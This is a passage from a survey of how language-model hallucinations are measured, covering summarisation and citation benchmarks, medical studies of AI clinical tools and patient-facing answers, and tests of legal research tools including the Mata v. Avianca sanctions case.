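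The larger number of articles makes it easier to tell good models apart. If a model's true hallucination rate is p, the rate measured on n articles will usually be within about 2√(p(1 − p)/n) of p. For a true rate of 3%, that margin is about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 articles and 0.4 with 7,700.

Rates rose sharply with the new collection, but this doesn't mean that the models got worse. Vectara found higher rates on complex articles, and generally on longer ones, and the new collection has more of both. The company also changed the prompt slightly. Rates from the old and new versions are therefore not comparable.

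Surprisingly, the model with the lowest rate at the relaunch was a lightweight one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model that Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

One possible explanation is that models trained to reason tend to draw conclusions, which the prompt forbids. This would fit Yuan and Zhang's finding that longer reasoning did not reliably make summaries more faithful. Another possible explanation is that the stronger models reword more. Godbole and Jia found that other verifiers tend to reject reworded claims, and HHEM may do the same. HHEM also ranked many pairs of models in the wrong order in Tamber and colleagues' comparison. But a gap of ten points is hard to attribute to the verifier alone.

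Google DeepMind (2024) introduced another test of this task, FACTS Grounding, and warned that progress can quickly overtake a benchmark. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which combines FACTS Grounding with three other tests, ranks Gemini 3 Pro first overall, but the model's accuracy on the grounding part was still only 69.0%, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. About three in ten of its answers failed, more than twice its failure rate on Vectara's test.

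### Finding and citing a source

For the second task, *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 950 opening questions: 250 each about law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Most of the legal questions come from the earlier study by Magesh and colleagues. Half of the research questions draw on papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half on papers with more than 1,000.

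After each of the first two answers, a second language model writes a follow-up question as the user, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims in the text of the answer.

The judge, which is also built on a language model, works in four steps for all subjects except programming:

1. It extracts claims that have a citation attached.
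2. It searches the web for the cited source, up to five times per claim, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads full web pages and PDFs and picks out the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most.
4. It gives two verdicts, one on whether the source exists as cited and one on whether the source supports the claim. If either fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Older judges such as SAFE use only the snippets that a search engine returns, so they can miss details in tables or footnotes. To test the new judge, two postgraduates spent around 10 hours labelling just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The new judge matched their joint labels 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. SAFE matched them 81.8% of the time on the second question, while the two postgraduates agreed with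 each other 92.5% of the time.

The new judge therefore falls slightly short of human agreement. The 87.9% figure doesn't show whether its mistakes are mainly false alarms or missed errors, so a reported rate of 30% could be several points too high or too low. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same judge marked all of them.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented software packages, imports and functions. It counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds even one.

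### What web search fixes

The table shows the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. The first three columns give the percentage of cited claims that failed, and the fourth gives the percentage of programming answers that failed.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
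| The same with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped most in research and medicine. Without it, a model has to recall both a specific paper or guideline and its details. About three quarters or more of the claims failed without search, while fewer than a third of Opus 4.5's claims failed with it.

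In law, search made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's rate of failed claims. The rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, but each figure rests on at most 1,500 claims, and chance could easily produce a two-point difference. Changing how much the model reasoned had a larger effect. Without search, the rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Search may have less to add in law because many of the questions concern established doctrine that models already know fairly well. But a third of the claims still failed, so there was room for improvement.

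The overall averages combine two units, whole answers for programming and claims for the other subjects. Without programming, Opus 4.5 with search averages 30.6% and GPT-5.2 with search 45.7%, so the gap between them for cited claims is about twice the gap between their overall averages.

### Real sources cited for things they don't contain

Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists and the citation is correct, but the paper stresses that the answers to its questions should not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss the error.

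This is the most common kind of failure in the benchmark, and search changes the proportions. The table gives the percentage of claims about research papers that failed each test.

| Model | Source not as cited | Content not supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| The same with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| The same with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

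A claim can fail both tests, so the columns overlap. Opus 4.5 with search had an overall failure rate of 29.6% on these questions, but only 7.0% of its claims had a bad reference. The other 22.6%, about three quarters of its failures, cited a real source that didn't support the claim. That share was nearly nine tenths for GPT-5.2 with search.

Search also made real citations more trustworthy. Of the claims by Opus 4.5 that had a correct reference, roughly 74% were unsupported without search and 24% with it. For GPT-5.2, the share fell less, from about 66% to 49%. The remaining errors take the longest to find, because the link works and the paper is on the right topic. The annotators spent 10 hours on about 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim, and few users will spend that long.

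Part of the problem is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so they wrote about these papers without the full text. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited far more encyclopedic sources than GPT, which more often cited research papers. They think this probably explains the difference between the two models. If so, some of Claude's lead comes from citing sources that are easier to read, and that lead would matter less to a scientist who needs the original paper.

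### Long conversations, more reasoning and obscure facts

The rates rose as conversations went on, except in programming. The models process the whole conversation each time they answer, including their own earlier mistakes, and sometimes build on those mistakes. Of the incorrect references that GPT-5.2 gave in its first answers about research, 20% reappeared later, compared with 4% for Opus 4.5. In programming, the rate fell over the three turns, apparently because the questions narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

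Reasoning before answering generally reduced unsupported content, but more reasoning didn't always reduce it further. GPT-5.2's rate of unsupported content on legal questions was 46.4% with reasoning off and lower at every level of effort. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Its answers became more detailed but not more reliable, so a reader would have had more unsupported claims to find.

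Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions to see when they decline to answer. Some questions were about artworks and papers that don't exist, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the obscure ones, possibly because a real but obscure paper leaves enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess. This fits with what Kalai and colleagues argue, that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. The results also suggest that asking a chatbot about something fictitious is a poor test of whether it will make things up about a minor court case.

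### Why 30% is not the everyday rate

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that the best system hallucinated in about 30 percent of cases, and Fan and colleagues also use the word "cases". The result doesn't show that three in ten ordinary chatbot answers are wrong.

The HalluHard benchmark was designed to maximise difficulty, according to C4DT's *HalluHard*, a project listing from a centre at EPFL, the Swiss university where the benchmark originated. Fan and colleagues wanted a test that models with search couldn't already pass. GPT-5 with reasoning and search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the answers in the key are wrong. On LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% even without search. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning but no search had a hallucination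 rate of 64.8%.

The scoring is also strict. A claim that the source only partly supports counts as a hallucination, and in law, so does a real case cited with the wrong year or page number. A lawyer would want to know about both errors, but neither is the same as an invented precedent.

A person's own rate depends on the mix of things they ask about. If a share w of the claims they receive concerns difficult material with an error rate of h, and the rest has an error rate of e, the overall rate is

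r = w·h + (1 − w)·e.

Suppose a model goes beyond its sources in 30% of difficult claims and 1% of easy ones. A casual user for whom 5% of claims are difficult would have an overall rate of about 2.5%, while a hospital consultant for whom half are difficult would have a rate of 15.5%. These shares of difficult claims are invented, and a benchmark can't supply the real ones, but they show why the two users could honestly disagree about how reliable the same model is.

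The 30% figure is also mostly a rate per claim, so the share of answers with at least one failure is almost certainly much higher.

Gemini 3 Pro appears in all three tests, and its results differ enormously.

| Test | Task | What counts as one failure | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summarise a supplied article | A summary | 13.6% |
| FACTS Grounding | Answer from a supplied document | An answer | 31.0% |
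| HalluHard, no search | Answer and cite from memory | A cited claim, or a programming answer | 61.9% |

Each of these rates describes one task scored in one way, so none is the model's "true" hallucination rate. A hospital or law firm choosing a system would learn more from testing candidate systems on a few hundred of its own questions.

### Newer models

On HalluHard, newer and larger models did better. From GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), the average hallucination rate without search fell from 71.8% to 58.8% with reasoning off, and from 64.8% to 53.8% with it on. Among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the rate was 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus.

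Vectara's results don't follow this pattern, since some of the strongest models did worse than a lightweight one. The two findings are compatible because a larger model contains more knowledge, which helps when the task is to recall a source or judge whether one is relevant. When the prompt already includes the whole source, that extra knowledge helps less and gives the model more to add beyond the source.

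These models are all about a year old, and their successors are considerably more capable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement that these figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours and had changed back by the next day.

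Either pair shows a fall of about two thirds or more, so the improvement is probably real, but the actual rate is much less certain. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as Astra's rate. The company also reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, so the version most people use may do worse. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's technical documentation gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the test resembles Vectara's task, HalluHard's or neither.

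The clinical test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues is better documented and also includes a 2026 model. About 15% of Claude Opus 5's claims were not fully supported by the guideline sections it was given, and neither a failed search nor an invented source can explain those claims.

Earlier models improved quickly on HalluHard, so models from late 2026 would probably have hallucination rates well below 30% with search. They would probably still cite real sources for claims those sources don't contain. Such errors were already the larger share in the best systems of 2025, and better search mostly removes citations to sources that don't exist.

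## Medicine: measured errors and their effect on clinical use

An unsupported sentence in a medical answer may be harmless, or it may lead someone to take three times the safe dose. Medical researchers therefore often grade errors by potential harm as well as counting them. The risk also depends on who reads the answer. A doctor who looks up a treatment has the training to question the answer, and a doctor who reads a summary of a patient's record can check it against the record. A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have no way to check the reply.

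Several recent studies also count omissions, such as the dialysis warning missing from all five velmorin answers in the first table. In most of the medical studies that count both omissions and invented statements, omissions are more common.

### Questions from clinicians

Primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care can send a specialist a written question about a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 of these questions into test cases and added 1,000 variants with altered details. Specialists rated how far the benefit outweighed the harm for 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Recommending a harmful action is an error of commission, and leaving out a beneficial one is an error of omission. An error counted as severe only if three physicians all rated it that way.

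One study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that use RAG. If a doctor had simply followed the advice, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases would have carried a potential for severe harm, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

That last figure may be somewhat inflated because the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect the software to cover. But *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omission, had a similar result. All six models had higher average scores for harm from omission than for harm from wrong content.

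For comparison, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also scored a doctor who did nothing. This carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any of the models. The result complicates the case for abstention, because a system that returns no passage adds no false statement, but the patient still needs treatment. A real doctor who got no answer would usually look elsewhere, so 37% overstates the risk of an empty result, though some risk remains.

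The study also tested whether doctors filter AI advice well. In a randomised experiment, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Their plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, but they often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4 and still scored lower than many AI systems alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or the model's. Expert review is the usual safeguard for generated answers, but here the physicians left out useful advice, and counting unsupported statements would not detect that loss.

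### The dispute over OpenEvidence

Researchers disagree about whether specialised clinical tools are better than general models. Much of the argument concerns OpenEvidence, whose reported errors included a dangerously high drug dose.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models without knowing which system had written which. The main measure was

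win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons.

OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7% for accuracy, compared with −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. These numbers measure preference rather than error, so a system could win every comparison with answers only slightly less wrong than its rivals'.

OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, which may have favored it. On questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations published by OpenAI, its lead in accuracy fell to 14.1%. Its largest lead in the main comparison, 38.8%, was for the quality of its sources, but the physicians in that comparison saw the answers without citations, so it is hard to know what they were rating. Two physicians looking at the same pair of answers agreed little more often than chance would predict on how easy the answers were to verify (a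 weighted kappa of 0.09).

Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, got the opposite result. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and the general models did better, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. EMARKETER cautions that part of the test used HealthBench, and that general models train on public data that includes medical exams. The medical publisher JMIR reported OpenEvidence's allegation that the researchers had asked to use its software for a competing product and published the study after the company refused.

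The specialised tools did better in the NOHARM results, which measure potential harm instead of preference, so the overall evidence probably favours them slightly. The results don't show that retrieval or citations are the reason. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did not check citations, and they suspect that the clinical tools come with carefully written instructions for giving medical advice.

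### Real references, uncertain support

OpenEvidence seems to have largely solved the problem of invented references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, also reports that the tool avoided fabricated citations, but that its accuracy varied in complex cases. Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the claims, and references that do not are a more common failure in current systems than invented ones.

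Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested whether cited sources supported the medical answers of older, general models. Their software, SourceCheckup, compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources from answers to 800 common medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

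Unless the answers were very short, those last two numbers mean that GPT-4o's errors clustered, with many unsupported statements in some answers and none in others. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but more than half of the answers were. A doctor who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of it.

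### Summaries of patient records

Researchers can check a model's summary of a consultation or hospital stay sentence by sentence against the source it was given. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this on an unusually large scale in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

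A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. Either error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
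| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is a share of the notes and the other a share of the much longer transcripts. Counting errors per note avoids this problem. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more often serious, since 44% were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

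About 30% of the hallucinations contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. For example, a note might record "no chest pain" for a patient who had complained of it. Copying sentences from the transcript would prevent most of these contradictions but not omissions. Copying from a conversation is also awkward because a patient may take many sentences to describe a simple symptom such as a cough.

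The instructions given to the model greatly affected the number of errors. The researchers tested 18 set-ups on the same 25 consultations. One revision of the prompt cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. In another set-up, the model broke the transcript into short facts before writing the note. Compared with the unrevised prompt, this raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. The result raises doubts about choosing evidence before writing, although the model here wrote the facts in its own words, whereas *Attribute First, then Generate* selects passages from the source.

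The best set-up produced 3 hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, and none of the omissions were major. That is about two omissions per note, while an earlier study found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the software because it uses the best of many attempts on the same few consultations, and the original prompts came from the team's own product. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current models may well do better.

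### A trial with real patients

Researchers at Stanford gave working doctors AI drafts of discharge summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital. According to Stanford (2026), the AI-generated summaries were safe, and providers who used the tool had lower burnout scores.

Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* describes a pilot in which eleven physicians received AI-drafted summaries by email for ten weeks and gave feedback on 100 of them. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated most of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm.

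These rates are per summary, while GPT-4's 1.47% is per sentence, so the 2% for hallucinations does not mean that the Stanford tool was less faithful than GPT-4. The doctors also reported only the errors they noticed, and a missing fact is easier to overlook than a false one. According to TechTarget, the researchers considered omissions the biggest remaining hurdle.

Physicians' own summaries contain errors too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared physicians' summaries with a model's for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers liked both equally, but the model's were more likely to contain errors. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, the model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36. Only one summary, written by the model, scored 4 or more.

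Other studies of medical summaries report hallucination rates as high as 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for such research. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. Without that analysis, a high rate could reflect errors ranging from misspelled names to invented diagnoses.

### Advice to patients

Google's AI Overviews now appear above the search results for most health questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench to Google in September 2026 and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. HealthBench includes, for each question, points that physicians thought a good answer should include and, often, claims it should avoid.

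A verifier compared the statements in the Overviews with the pages they cited. After correcting for the verifier's tendency to reject supported statements, the researchers estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements they could check had support. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

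GPT-4.1 then graded the answers against the physicians' lists. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost, and false statements for 11%. The completeness score was low partly because HealthBench's criteria were written for longer answers.

Errors that physicians had anticipated were still common. For 2,065 of the answered questions, the list named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. This figure probably misses some errors. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) points out that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a physician thought of it in advance, and that there are endless ways to give bad advice.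 In 94.9% of the emergencies, however, the Overviews recommended care with suitable urgency.

The share of supported statements in an Overview had almost no correlation (0.01) with its combined score for accuracy and completeness, and Overviews that cited no sources scored about as well as those that did. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini, the model behind the Overviews, may rely mainly on its training and find sources afterwards. Errors by the verifier and the grader would weaken any real correlation, so this result doesn't prove that support is worthless. But patients can't take citations as a sign that an Overview's advice is right.

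Draelos and colleagues had physicians judge how four chatbots from late 2024 answered 222 questions of the kind patients type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers were problematic, and 5% to 13% were unsafe, meaning that following them could cause harm. Only one physician judged each answer, and the chatbots are now well out of date.

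The study is still useful because it counted an answer as problematic if it failed to ask a critical question about the patient, such as whether someone who reports "period bleeding" has already gone through menopause. Chatbots can ask such questions, though they often don't, while a system that only copies passages can't unless its developers add a separate step. The father with kidney disease would have benefited more from "Does he have any other conditions?" than from any sentence in the leaflet about the ordinary dose.

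### False details in the question

Medical prompts can contain false details because patients misremember test results and doctors copy old mistakes from one record to the next. A model that accepts a false detail can base its whole answer on it. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested six chatbots on 300 medical queries, each containing a fabricated detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). The chatbots accepted the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. The researchers also tried adding a one-line caution to the query, and Omar concluded that small safeguards can make a big difference.

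*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Medical Hallucination Benchmark, a much larger test of the same weakness. It has 4,695 samples with 14 kinds of trap, including invented drugs, nonexistent guidelines, outdated treatments and unsafe advice. Some samples are conversations in which an earlier message contains the trap. In one, a user has chest pain and is sweating, the assistant has already blamed stress, and the user asks for the best way to rest. A good reply has to send the user for emergency care instead of advising on rest. The other samples are case reports with a misleading question, such as one that asks for a tumour's "CRHI", an index that doesn't exist.

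Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traps and the scoring criteria, and 60 physicians reviewed them. Another model then judged the answers against 20,288 criteria in total. The hallucination rate is

criteria failed / criteria assessed.

| Model | Conversations | Case reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% |
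| Qwen3 235B | 51.3% | 62.4% |

On the two sets combined, the rates ranged from 29.1% for Claude to 59.0% for Qwen.

The hallucination rates count omissions as well as invented content. For example, the question about the CRHI has three criteria: the answer must not accept the index, must not invent a value for it, and must discuss the patient's kidney function. A model that answered only "There is no such index" would have a hallucination rate of 33% on that question, although it had invented nothing. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates don't measure severity. Two of the tested models were also used to run the test. Gemini, which did best on the case reports, generated the traps, and DeepSeek-R1 judged the answers. All the models are from 2025.

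Both tests use deliberate traps, so neither measures the error rate in everyday use. Copying offers some protection against this kind of error. No medical guideline mentions serum neurostatin, so a system that can only copy from guidelines should find nothing to return. But if the false detail is already in the patient's record, a system that copies from the record will repeat it exactly and link to it.

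### Whether errors keep doctors away

Doctors are using AI despite these problems. EMARKETER cites a March 2026 report from Doximity, a professional network for physicians, in which 74% of physicians used AI daily, up ten percentage points from a year earlier. It also says about two thirds of US physicians use OpenEvidence. DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* gives the company's figure of over 40% for daily use, but warns that no published method defines "daily use".

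These figures count users and don't show how many decisions depend on an AI system's answers. Many surveys would count a doctor as a daily user if they dictated letters to an AI system every morning but never asked it about a drug. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that hallucination is preventing adoption in general.

Accuracy seems to have more influence on how doctors use AI. At Stanford, the software only drafted the summaries, and physicians reviewed them. According to TechTarget, burnout improved but the time spent did not, apparently because the doctors found it less tiring to correct a draft than to start from a blank page. A tool that leaves something out of a quarter of its drafts can still be used this way, provided the doctors catch the omissions.

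Other obstacles have little to do with accuracy. DataDrivenMed reports that psychiatrists raised the sharpest concerns about bias and liability. It also advises trainees whose hospital has no AI policy to act as if they had an individual account with no BAA, the contract that US privacy law requires before a company handles patient data for a hospital. Even a perfectly accurate tool would need that contract. Habit matters too. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave physicians access to GPT-5.4, but some barely used it and missed much of the benefit.

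There is less evidence on whether doctors open the citations. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, found that doctors checked answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, reread them, or challenged the model with further questions. Some also checked the references, which gave them a sense of security. One doctor preferred Perplexity because "I can check which sources it uses". Checking which sources were used would expose a dubious website, but it wouldn't show that a respectable guideline had been cited for something it doesn't recommend.

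### What regulators expect a doctor to be able to check

US law gives developers a reason to show their sources. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device and so falls outside the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. One condition is that the software is intended to let professionals "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In its guidance on clinical decision support, the agency asks developers to describe the logic and data behind the recommendations in plain language.

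Quoting a passage from a guideline can help meet this condition, because the doctor can read the evidence next to the advice, but the quotation has to support all of the advice. Claude Opus 5's quotations were all real but often left part of a clinical claim unsupported, so a doctor who read every one might still have reviewed only part of the basis. If a model writes its answer from memory and finds a source afterwards, as Agnoli and colleagues suspect Google's Overviews do, the source was never the basis for the answer. Choosing the evidence first fits the wording of the law much better. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a developer can't use it for a tool that advises patients.

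The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption. Its Rule 11 classifies software mainly by the harm that decisions based on it could cause. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally belongs to class IIa. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, it belongs to class III, the strictest. Quoting a source doesn't move a product into a lower class. Accurate citations may still help a developer get approval, since *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* lists inaccurate citations among the factors that complicate certifying medical products.

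## Law: errors in research tools and the response of courts and lawyers

Errors in legal answers are better documented publicly than errors in medical ones, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for them and judges often describe them in published decisions. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of court decisions involving such errors, that the judge punished them both for the original mistake and for failing to correct it promptly.

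Companies that sell legal research tools said retrieving real documents would prevent hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

### What the 2024 test of research tools found

Magesh and colleagues tested those claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they couldn't select only those that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or has changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

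Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted false statements and unsupported citations as hallucinations, and refusals and answers without citations as incomplete. A second grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
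| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when given no documents. But Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters' own practice guides, had a low rate mostly because it left questions unanswered. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rates are about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

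Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI had written answers of that length and made errors at its usual rate per word, about 26% of them would have contained an error. By that rough calculation, length explains around half of the gap between the two tools.

The causes of the hallucinations also differed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Westlaw's main problem was faulty reasoning about text that often looked relevant, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers.

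Quoting the source would have prevented some of these errors. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The opinion reads "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection". A reader shown that sentence would have seen that this was the position of Linden, the defendant, and not the court.

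Copying text directly from the sources would not have prevented other errors. Lexis+ AI reported that a Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited a real case that mentions the law, but in that case the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. An extractive system that copied the court's description of the law without the ruling would have misled the reader in the same way.

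Magesh and colleagues also noticed Westlaw answers that repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any to cases marked as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of answers removed only the citation, which was the reader's easiest way to discover that the case had been overruled.

The questions were hard by design, so 17% to 33% is not the rate a lawyer would see in ordinary work. The tools have also changed since. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test and said, "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That is a much narrower promise, since it only requires each link to lead to a real document. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it after the researchers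 had published their first results.

### Newer tests, without the largest vendors

The most substantial later test is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025, it tested ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions from large law firms. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and style and suitability 10%.

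The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the specialised products scored 78% to 81%. The specialised products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources.

The result is encouraging for AI research, but the accuracy score doesn't measure only hallucination. Graders gave partial credit, and an answer could lose points by omitting something, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of answers contained a hallucination. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost points for omissions because they wrote shorter answers, and notes that they had fewer scores of zero. ChatGPT sometimes earned points by saying that it couldn't find a judgment and then answering from memory, but a lawyer can't cite such an answer.

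The questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, which removes one of the harder steps. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower. Vendors could withdraw before publication, which may have left the stronger products in the results. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

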